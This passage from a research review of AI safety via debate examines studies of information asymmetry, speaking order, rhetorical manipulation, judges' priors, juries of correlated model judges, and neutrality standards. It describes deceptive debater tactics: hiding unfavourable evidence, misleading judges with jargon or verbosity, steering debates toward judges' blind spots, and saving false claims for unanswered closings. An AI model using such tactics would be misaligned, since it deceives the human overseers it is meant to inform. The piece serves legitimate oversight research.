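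The last row is more realistic, because the judge doesn't know whether the defender of A has the table. The defender shows a favourable table in 30 debates, hides an unfavourable one in 30, and has no table in the remaining 40. The judge therefore sees no table in 70 debates. B is right in 50 of these, namely the 30 with a hidden table and 20 of the 40 without one. Picking B whenever no table is shown gives 30 + 50 = 80 correct verdicts. All 20 mistakes go against an honest defender of A who had no table.

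Real judges may not be sceptical enough. The human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* knew that a consultant had read the whole story and had an even chance of defending the wrong answer, yet dishonest human consultants deceived them 40% of the time. Few experiments have tested how model judges respond when one debater has a longer document, a better search tool or the only means of running code. A direct test would compare what happens when the decisive passage is given to both debaters, to only the one it helps, to only the one it hurts, and to neither. It would also vary whether the judge knows who has the passage.

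### Groups that fail to pool their clues

The closest evidence comes from cooperative groups. Psychologists use *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a collection of 65 such tasks for language models.

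In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't, but the agents don't know that their facts differ. The first agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and the second knows that a dam is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

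Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussing the tasks, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion. Good individual reasoning didn't reliably produce good group decisions, and several GPT-5 versions did no better than smaller models. Human groups also struggled on the three tasks Li and colleagues gave them, reaching 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

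The tasks are deliberately misleading, so we can't infer from the 30.1% figure how often ordinary discussions fail. GPT-4.1 generated most of them, and Li and colleagues kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely with some missing.

Li and colleagues found that agents often settled on an option before the private facts came up, and didn't ask what the others knew. Better agents noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more. The problem was worse in larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks.

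Li and colleagues tested whether the agents also failed to reason from the facts by automatically adding everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so these models could reason from the facts once they had them.

In HiddenBench, telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent raised accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 49.2%, but the same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. These dissenters still had to reach a decision with their group. Debaters with assigned sides are less likely to agree too soon, and each has a reason to mention private facts that help its case. But unlike the agents in HiddenBench, each also has a reason to hide facts that hurt its case.

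### Sharing and checking the evidence

The simplest remedy is a *shared evidence pool*, which gives both debaters every document that either can use. The judge doesn't have to read all of it. With a pool, the only remaining difference in access to information is between the debaters and the judge, which debate seems better able to overcome. In the hospital case, the defender of B would have page 31 and could quote it, even if the judge never opened the report.

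A shared pool of evidence is hard to maintain when debaters search for evidence during the debate. The designer could then impose a *disclosure duty* on each debater to hand over relevant material, even if it helps the other side. Telling debaters to disclose may not be enough. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information, the agents scored 46.7% on three tasks, compared with 73.3% for an agent that had all the facts from the start. These agents had no reason to hide anything, so opposing debaters would probably comply less.

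With language models, however, the designer controls the software that supplies the documents and can have it copy every page that one debater retrieves into the other's context, so nobody has to rely on the debater's honesty. If copying everything is impractical, the software can give the opponent and the judge a list of what each side retrieved. The opponent would then know what to ask for, and the judge would know when a debater's silence about a document is suspicious.

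Another option is to require some disclosure in each round. In Li and colleagues' structured discussion, every agent spent two rounds sharing one or two important facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Three models that had scored 4% to 17% on the 18 tasks without this structure scored 73% to 80% with it. An equivalent rule for debaters would make each side state the strongest fact against its own answer. A debater could state a trivial fact instead to protect its chances of winning, so the opponent would need access to the same documents to expose the evasion.

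Checking quotations against the text can confirm that they are genuine, but a genuine passage can still be unrepresentative. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment, judges could click on a snippet to see it highlighted in the story, which makes it easier to notice missing context. The number of quotations may also need a limit, because in the same experiment, when judges also saw the arguments, each additional snippet made them about four percentage points more likely to pick the answer it supported.

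Some evidence, such as an image, has no exact wording for a quotation tool to check. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models debated questions about images that the judge couldn't see, so an eloquent debater could lead the judge to a false conclusion by describing something that wasn't in the image. The researchers suggest giving the judge partial access to the image. A designer could, for instance, let each debater show the judge the small region its claim depends on, and let the opponent show the surrounding area.

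## How much do speaking order, length and style decide?

Two debaters with the same evidence can have unequal chances of winning if one speaks last, writes more or sounds more like an expert. Speaking order is the easiest of these advantages to analyse, because a designer can work out in advance who can reply to what.

### The extra reply

Suppose the two hospital debaters take turns for three rounds, and the defender of summary A always goes first. The defender of summary B can reply to all three of the opponent's speeches, but the defender of A can reply to only two, because the third ends the debate. If that final speech misquotes page 2, the judge never hears a correction. Over n rounds, the second speaker gets n replies and the first gets n − 1.

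In a simultaneous debate of n rounds, both sides get n − 1 replies. The designer can also test whether reading order affects the judge's decision by swapping the two speeches in each round, since neither answers the other. The swap fails in a sequential debate because the second speaker's reply would come before the speech it answers. The closest substitute is a new debate with the other side opening, but that changes the speeches as well as their order.

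Carro and colleagues used both formats for their moral and opinion questions. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, two on each question, with each model speaking first in one of them. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 debates, and would rarely win more than 162 (56%) by chance. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. o3 won 76% of those debates overall, which left less room for order to matter.

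In simultaneous debates, o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. Claude won 63% against Gemini and 56% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 56% against Gemini. These rates average over presentation order, so they reflect each model's strength rather than the effect of its position. Only the bottom two models changed places between formats. GPT-4o was 53 Elo points ahead of Gemini in simultaneous debates and six points behind it in sequential ones.

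The second speaker's advantage may come partly from the side it defended. In the sequential debates, the opener chose its side and the other model had to take the other. Having each model open once doesn't balance the sides, because if both models would choose the same side, the second speaker defends the other one both times. Openers also often chose a side against their own beliefs to suit the judge described in their prompt. If the real judge shared the openers' beliefs, it would often have favoured the side left to the second speaker. Assigning sides by a coin flip would rule this out.

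Older language models also favoured the last speaker when judging debates. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) used 1,300 written debates between people, selected so that the audience had voted for the last speaker in exactly half. When the prompt called the two sides A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker 64% of the time and GPT-4 did so 55% of the time.

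Both models also favoured the side that the judge's instructions listed second. Labels affected the verdicts too. When the experimenters swapped the labels 1 and −1 between the two sides, GPT-4 changed 177 verdicts, and 166 of those changes favoured whichever side was labelled −1. These models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that speaking order, listing order and labels need separate tests.

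### When the first speaker gains

Cooperative discussions can instead favor the model that speaks first. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two copies of a weak model and one stronger model discuss multiple-choice questions in turn for four rounds and then vote. When the strong and weak models had disagreed beforehand and the group settled on one of their two answers, it chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Accuracy on all questions was 68.8% when the strong model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

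In a discussion, everyone after the first speaker has read its answer and can adopt it. In a debate with fixed sides, the opponent can't change its answer, so the first speaker can only persuade the judge. First speakers can therefore have an advantage in discussions even if last speakers have one in debates with fixed sides.

A prompt that made the strong model less agreeable restored some of the influence that model had lost. When the strong model spoke last, the group chose its answer 9.6 points more often, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Also making the weak models more agreeable gave the strong model even more influence but lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%, which suggests that the weak models had something useful to contribute.

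The advantage of speaking first can also fade during a debate. Bandaru and colleagues tested Republican, Democratic and neutral agents in all six speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all the agents' attitudes leaned towards the party that opened the debate, mainly in the first rounds. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were about the same whichever agent had spoken first.

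### Rhetoric with equal evidence

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway human judges when both sides have the same evidence. In this October 2026 experiment, two models argued about who had committed the crime in a detective story. One accused the culprit and the other the innocent character whom readers had suspected most. Both models had the whole story and could not add facts, while the judges saw only the debate. The models took turns giving a reconstruction of events, an argument and a rebuttal.

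The experimenters then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- *Anchoring*: it keeps returning to the facts in its opening speech.
- *Verbosity*: it uses more words and adds a supporting reason.
- *Fallacies*: it relies on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations.
- *Jargon*: it uses legal or forensic language that adds no substance.

The researchers applied each manipulation to each side in two versions, which gave 16 altered debates per story. Adding one unaltered debate for each of the four stories brought the total to 68. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they identified the culprit.

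The main analysis was a logistic regression,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βX

where p is the probability that a judge picks the first speaker. X is +1 if the first speaker's speeches are manipulated, −1 if the second speaker's are, and 0 if neither's are. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366.

| Manipulated side | Judges | Picked the first speaker | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
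| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The reported shift towards the manipulated side is 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002), which is half the gap between the last two estimates. Differences between the stories can't explain the shift, because the experimenters manipulated each side of every story equally often.

Compared with the unaltered debates, manipulation helped the second speaker by 21 points but didn't help the first speaker at all. The regression assumes that both sides benefit equally on the log-odds scale, and its estimate for the unaltered debates is almost ten points too low. The mismatch could be due to chance, since that group had only 72 judges, or manipulation may help only the side that is behind.

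The separate estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant by itself, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this mixture of techniques sways people, but it doesn't show which of the techniques do.

Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and otherwise regenerated it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and ordinary jargon or padding may do less. The selected rhetoric may be more relevant to a debater in training, since training also keeps whatever persuades the judge. The models' own verdicts look much worse, but they overstate how easily the models are misled, because the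 experimenters selected the debates for exactly this kind of shift. The models identified the culprit 78% of the time when the manipulation helped the culprit's accuser and 28% when it helped the other side.

The opponent also never responded to the manipulation, because the experimenters rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. Nobody could point out a fallacy or ask what the jargon meant. This design isolates the effect of the rewriting, but it removes the safeguard that debate is supposed to provide. An opponent who could reply might reduce the shift.

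Judges would have needed such help, because few noticed the manipulation. About 55% reported biased arguing in the altered debates, compared with 49% in the unaltered ones. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% named the technique. Judges who identified the manipulated side were less likely to have voted for it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). However, judges answered these questions after giving their verdict, and they may have been quicker to see bias in a side they had just rejected.

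### A first-speaker advantage or two easier stories?

The human judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the unaltered debates, where they were right 75% and 32% of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, which they balanced by having the culprit's accuser speak first in two of the four stories.

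But they never ran the same story in both orders. The 63% is the accuracy on the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and the 41% is for those about a missing briefcase and a stolen trophy. If the first two were easier to judge from a short debate, this gap would appear even if order had no effect. Four stories are too few for differences in difficulty to average out.

The model judges' verdicts on the four unaltered debates are some evidence against this explanation. The models picked the first speaker 9 times out of 24 (38%), while people did so 71% of the time. If first speakers just happened to have the stronger cases, we would expect the models to pick them more often too, unless people and models are swayed by different things. Either way, a first-speaker advantage among people may not carry over to model judges.

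The same problem affects the suggestion that judges should focus on physical evidence. People who cited such evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the others. However, the stories differ in how much physical evidence they contain. In the quarterback story, a packed lunch in a locker exposes the culprit's lie, whereas the briefcase story depends mostly on the ages and manners of four railway porters. Asking judges to focus on physical evidence may help, but this comparison can't show that it does.

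### Engagement or agreement?

Turn-taking might at least make the participants engage with one another more. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, compared turn structures in a March 2026 experiment where three small models forecast how 20 news events would affect US inflation. Each discussion had two rounds. Engagement was the share of turns that named another model along with a word such as "agree" or "challenge". Convergence was

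1 − (variance of the final forecasts / variance of the first-round forecasts)

with negative values counted as zero.

| What each model sees | Engagement | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier speeches in the same round | 32.0% | 0.43 |
| All speeches from the previous round | 28.2% | 0.36 |
| The previous round, with the lowest-ranked model silenced | 25.6% | 0.65 |
| Nothing from the others | – | 0.33 |

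Zargari Marandi concludes that engagement trades off against convergence. The evidence is the contrast between the first and third rows, which differ statistically significantly on both measures. The first two rows, which are the closest to sequential and simultaneous debate, do not differ significantly on either measure.

Convergence is also a doubtful measure here. Silencing a model may reduce the variance by removing an outlying forecast, even if no model changes its forecast. Models that never saw one another's work still scored 0.33, probably because the formula counts random falls in variance but treats random rises as zero. The experiment had no opposing sides and didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show which structure leads to better verdicts.

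### What each remedy removes

Running the debate twice with the speaking order swapped removes the advantage of position on average. The designer should also swap the sides' labels and the order in which the judge's instructions list them. If the judge picks the first speaker both times, the designer learns that position influenced the judge, but still doesn't know which side is right. Swapping also doesn't remove advantages that a debater keeps in both positions, such as longer speeches or a more expert tone.

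If the main worry is that one side gets the last word, the debaters can take turns until the final round and then write their closings simultaneously. Over three rounds, each side can then reply to two of the other's speeches. This removes the second speaker's extra reply, but it leaves both closings unanswered, so either side can save a false claim for the end, as trained critics have learned to do. A ban on new claims in closings would help if someone enforced it. One side still describes the case first, and the judge still reads one closing before the other, so the designer should also swap who opens and whose closing is read first.

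*Length limits* remove the advantage of sheer volume, which critics in training have exploited, but speeches can still differ in length below the limit. Judging by the minimum reading times that Liu and colleagues set, their debates ran from about 610 to 830 words in total, less than the 900 that a limit of 150 words for each of the six speeches would allow. Their verbosity manipulation also added a supporting reason, so some of its effect may have come from a better argument rather than padding, and a strict limit would cut both.

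Hiding who wrote an argument prevents a reader from favouring a particular author. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) examined cooperative discussions in which two copies of the same model disagreed, and measured how often a model switched to the other's answer minus how often it kept its own. Identical copies should score about zero on average. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.608, so it switched far too readily. The score fell to 0.024 when the prompt no longer identified which answer was the model's own. These results cover participants revising their own answers, and a judge may react differently to names.

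Anonymising debaters also doesn't change the order, length or style of their speeches. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 anonymised debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. The human raters generally gave the model higher marks for presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but equal marks on most measures of substance. The model won 51.2% of the time, so its better presentation didn't give it a clear overall advantage with these raters.

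To remove differences in style, a designer could have a separate model restyle both sides' speeches in the same plain language before the judge reads them. This should remove most jargon and emotive wording, but it won't correct fallacies or supply missing evidence. The rewriting can also change an argument's meaning, for instance by dropping a "may", which the judges tested by Chen and colleagues seldom noticed. Each debater could check the new version of its own speech and object to changes. If the judge still reaches different verdicts on the original and restyled debates, someone has to compare the two texts to find out whether style swayed the judge or the rewriting changed the case.

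## Can judges set aside their prior beliefs, and do juries help?

Equal speaking time and equal evidence don't guarantee an even contest if the judge favours one side from the start. If a judge begins the hospital debate at odds of 4 to 1 (80%) for summary A and hears equally strong arguments from both sides, the arguments cancel out and A wins. To bring the judge to even odds, the defender of B would have to shift the odds by a factor four times as large as its opponent's.

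This judge may have done nothing wrong, because a prior belief that rests on good evidence should count. *Confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes, is a different problem. A judge with this bias might let A's argument triple the odds for A, but let B's equally good argument divide them by only 1.5. The odds for A would become 4 × 3 / 1.5 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89%, so a balanced debate would strengthen the judge's original view.

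Researchers record each judge's answer and confidence before and after the debate. The change in accuracy is the share of judges who switch from wrong to right, minus the share who go from right to wrong. These measurements can't distinguish a justified prior from confirmation bias, because nobody knows exactly how strong the arguments were.

### Believers and sceptics

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o, both with reference sources, argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The judge could question either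 copy. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse and sceptics better, though that contrast could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Before the debates, the two groups were within about two points of each other, so their general beliefs hardly predicted their answers to these particular claims. The experiment is therefore a mild test of whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief.

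Judges in Rahman and colleagues' study seem to have deferred to a consultant who disagreed with them more than they resisted, although the paper suggests that they often resisted. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge abandoned that answer in about 60% of sessions. In these sessions, judges switched 75% of the time when they had been wrong and 51% of the time when they had been right. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of sessions with debate, compared with 22.9% with consultancy.

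Judges' confidence was also more realistic after a debate than after a consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

### Judges who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 study with 507 human participants, used topics on which many people would start with a false belief. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements that followed from the general ones, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus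 4.5 debated the specific statements in three simultaneous rounds, and the participants answered again.

Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's lower starting accuracy gave it more room to improve, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. After the debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who had been right switched away from it. After consultancy, 16 of the 39 who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and 18 of the 41 who had been right switched away from it. People who started out wrong were therefore much more likely to switch than people who started out right, but only after a debate. Consultancy raised average confidence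 more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

The final 57.6% is still not reliably better than a coin toss, since its margin of error is about ten points. People who started with the false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but most of them still ended up wrong. In a separate group of 127 people who read a debate before discussing it, 63.0% chose the correct answer after reading, which is reliably above half.

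### Judges that already know the answer

The study also tested models as judges, at first without assigning them any beliefs. The table shows their accuracy before and after reading the debates.

| Model judge | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
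| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

These models probably knew most of the facts from training, so a debate could teach them less than it could teach people, and it could turn more correct answers into wrong ones. Suppose a debate makes a judge switch 10% of its answers, regardless of whether they are right. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy loses 8.5 points and gains 1.5, which leaves it at 78%. One that starts at 41% loses 4.1 points and gains 5.9, so its accuracy rises slightly. Claude's accuracy could therefore have fallen because it switched answers indiscriminately, even if the false arguments were no more persuasive than the true ones. GPT-5.2 must have been more selective, because its accuracy rose from a similar starting point.

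The researchers gave each judge a prior belief by writing a true or false general belief into its instructions. Claude judges with a false belief were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro judges improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers also told judges to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its answer may have given more weight to the first of these instructions.

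That helps to explain an apparent conflict with Rahman and colleagues, who found that personas made model judges more accurate. They gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. With these personas, it was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona it was right 69.8% of the time, and people were right 70.1% of the time. In the October 2026 study, GPT-4o was right 60.9% of the time after a debate when it had an assigned belief, and 84.9% when it had none.

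The personas and the assigned beliefs were very different interventions. In the October 2026 study, half of the judges were assigned a false general belief, chosen because it implied the wrong specific answer. The COVID-19 personas were tied much less closely to any one claim, as the similar starting scores of sceptics and mainstream believers suggest. GPT-4o could therefore stay in character and still follow the evidence. The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment could also cite sources that the judge might not have known. It remains unclear why the personas raised accuracy. They didn't make the model better at imitating debate participants, since it agreed with the participants 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one.

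### Checking an answer one already trusts

Trusting a consultant whose answer was assigned at random is no better than guessing, but a person who supervises a capable model will usually get the right answer by trusting it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

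GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants ended up right 74% of the time without the guidance and 73% with it, so accepting every answer would have worked at least as well as checking. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support for its answer. Experts reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

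Finding nothing that contradicts an answer is weak evidence that it is right, so becoming somewhat more confident can be reasonable in a single case. But people who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues found the opposite, which they attribute to confirmation bias. Their experiment can't rule out that the research was too hard, because no group researched the questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer.

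In an earlier experiment of theirs, participants could chat with GPT-3.5 about a question, and half of them also read its arguments for both answers, a brief form of debate. Participants were right 69% of the time without these arguments and 73% with them, while the model was right 75% of the time on its own. So a debate that beats a random consultant may still be worse than deferring to a model that is usually right.

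### When a jury corrects errors and when it multiplies them

If one judge has the wrong prior belief, other judges might outvote it. The classic argument for this is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem about majority votes between two options, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Jury Theorems*. If jurors are competent (more likely to be right than wrong) and make their errors independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the jury grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

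Take three jurors who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

With nine such jurors, the figure is 90.1%.

Now suppose the jurors share a misconception that affects a fifth of the questions. Each juror is right 30% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest, so each juror's overall accuracy is still 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%.

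| Jurors (invented example) | Ordinary questions | Questions in the blind spot | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 80.4% |

The larger jury is better overall but much worse in the blind spot, where most of its members are usually wrong. A designer who checked only the overall figure would miss this.

Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can make the problem worse by steering a debate towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes *debate by jury*, with several human judges, as a partial remedy. It helps when the jurors' errors are largely uncorrelated, because an argument that exploits one juror's weakness may fail with the others. When jurors share a bias, adding up their votes can amplify it.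 If a dishonest debater in the example could always steer the debate towards the jurors' blind spots, one juror would be right 30% of the time and nine jurors together only 9.9%.

Model judges share many errors even when different companies make them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how two sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The number of effectively independent votes is

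n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge reached 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never give more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes. On this and two similar datasets, Kohli found 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, which suggests that human juries have more to gain.

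Small models that marked answers as correct or incorrect gave a similar result. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points more than its best member.

### Juries after a debate

The October 2026 study tested juries of both kinds. For the human juries, the researchers put 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They compared a simple majority vote with *confidence-weighted voting*, in which a more confident juror's vote counts for more. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards with the weighted vote, and from 43.1% to 62.5% with the simple majority. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028).

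Most of the juries' improvement probably came from the debate itself. In the three experiments that supplied the jurors, about 59% of individuals were right after reading a debate. A majority of three independent jurors with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%. So voting seems to have added about four points, and confidence weighting perhaps three more, though 72 juries are too few to measure such differences precisely.

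No voting rule significantly raised the accuracy of model juries between the first answers and the final verdict. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% to 53.8% with a simple majority and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted votes. Seven copies did not do significantly better. But the design left little room for voting to improve accuracy. The researchers assigned a false belief to the majority in half of the panels, and Claude rarely abandoned an assigned belief after a debate. Most verdicts therefore matched the belief assigned to the majority.

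In some panels, the judges read one another's reasons before giving a final answer. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers.

| Panel | Minority was right and gave way | Minority was wrong and gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

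In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones. In the three-judge panels, this happened even though the correct minorities were slightly more confident, but the difference in how often minorities gave way wasn't significant once the researchers allowed for confidence. The researchers suggest that false positions may have been more persuasive, or that judges with a false belief may have committed to it more strongly. Requiring a consensus lowered the uniform panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion.

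In mixed panels, judges in a wrong minority changed their answers more often, and discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The debate before this discussion had slightly lowered their accuracy. Mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it isn't clear whether the different models or the personas helped.

Group discussion didn't improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% after they read the debate and 62.2% after they discussed it for up to ten minutes. A designer who wants a jury should therefore collect its votes before any discussion, as the D3 scoring system does with its persona jurors. The study didn't test panels of different models that vote separately, which should work best according to jury theory.

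## What is equal weight when there is no agreed answer?

Many moral and political questions have no ground truth, so people who want a fair evaluation often ask that each side get equal weight. Equal weight can mean at least four things.

Suppose a model has to write a 600-word briefing on whether the hospital group should extend evening clinics to all its hospitals. In the trial, waiting times fell at four hospitals and rose at two, but many supporters of the clinics believe they fell at all six. Opponents would rather spend the money on ambulances.

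| Standard | What the briefing would contain | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 300 words for each side | Whether either side's claims are true |
| Equal quality of advocacy | The best case that a skilled advocate could make for each side | How long each case should be, and who rates its quality |
| Weight in proportion to evidence | A plain statement that waits fell at four hospitals and rose at two, with most room for the best-supported claims | How much a shorter wait is worth |
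| Approval by both sides | An account that supporters and opponents both accept as fair to their view | Whether those readers are well informed |

These standards can conflict, because equal quality can require unequal space. A skilled advocate for the clinics would drop the claim about all six hospitals and argue that four out of six is a good result. The opponents might need more words to explain what else the money could buy. Equal quality is also hard to guarantee when one model writes both cases, since simulated partisans tend to drift towards the model's own view.

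Giving both sides equal space can mislead readers when part of the question is factual. If the briefing gave 100 words to the claim that waits fell everywhere and 100 words to the table on page 31, readers would think the matter was still in dispute. This is *false balance*: presenting a claim and its denial as if they had similar support when the evidence clearly favours one of them. A writer can avoid it by using the evidence to state how many hospitals improved, and giving the two sides equal space only on whether the clinics are worth the money. But some factual questions are unsettled too. Six hospitals may be too few to show whether the clinics caused the shorter waits, so a briefing that presented one explanation as established would also mislead.

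A judge gives equal weight when it responds equally to equally good arguments. It may still end up choosing a side, so equal weight differs from *neutrality*, which means favouring neither side in the final answer. A judge could be neutral by declaring every debate a tie, though it may not have weighed any of the arguments.

### Asking both sides whether an answer is fair

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues that "objectivity" is too vague to guide a model, because an entirely true answer can still mislead by leaving out facts. Stray proposes *maximum equal approval* instead. Surveyors show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents a range of views, including their own. Among the answers that both sides approve at equal rates, the best is the one with the highest rate. Stray presents this as a way to quantify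 Wikipedia's neutrality policy, whose test is whether the main participants in a dispute would agree that an article describes their views accurately.

Suppose surveyors test four versions of the hospital briefing:

| Briefing (invented results) | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for extending the clinics | 88% | 22% |
| Gives both cases in detail | 61% | 60% |
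| Gives both cases, with more detail for the clinics | 84% | 62% |
| Says only that opinions differ | 35% | 35% |

If the two approval rates had to be exactly equal, the uninformative last briefing would win. With a tolerance of five points, the second would win. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. This could mean the highest approval from the less satisfied side, in which case the third briefing would win with 62%, despite a gap of 22 points. So a designer has to choose a tolerance and survey enough people to apply it. With 100 people on each side, the gap between two rates near 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Reducing that to five points takes roughly 740 people per side.

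Surveys of this size are impractical for every answer a model gives, so Stray suggests training a model to predict people's approval. That would make the process practical but also vulnerable to judge hacking.

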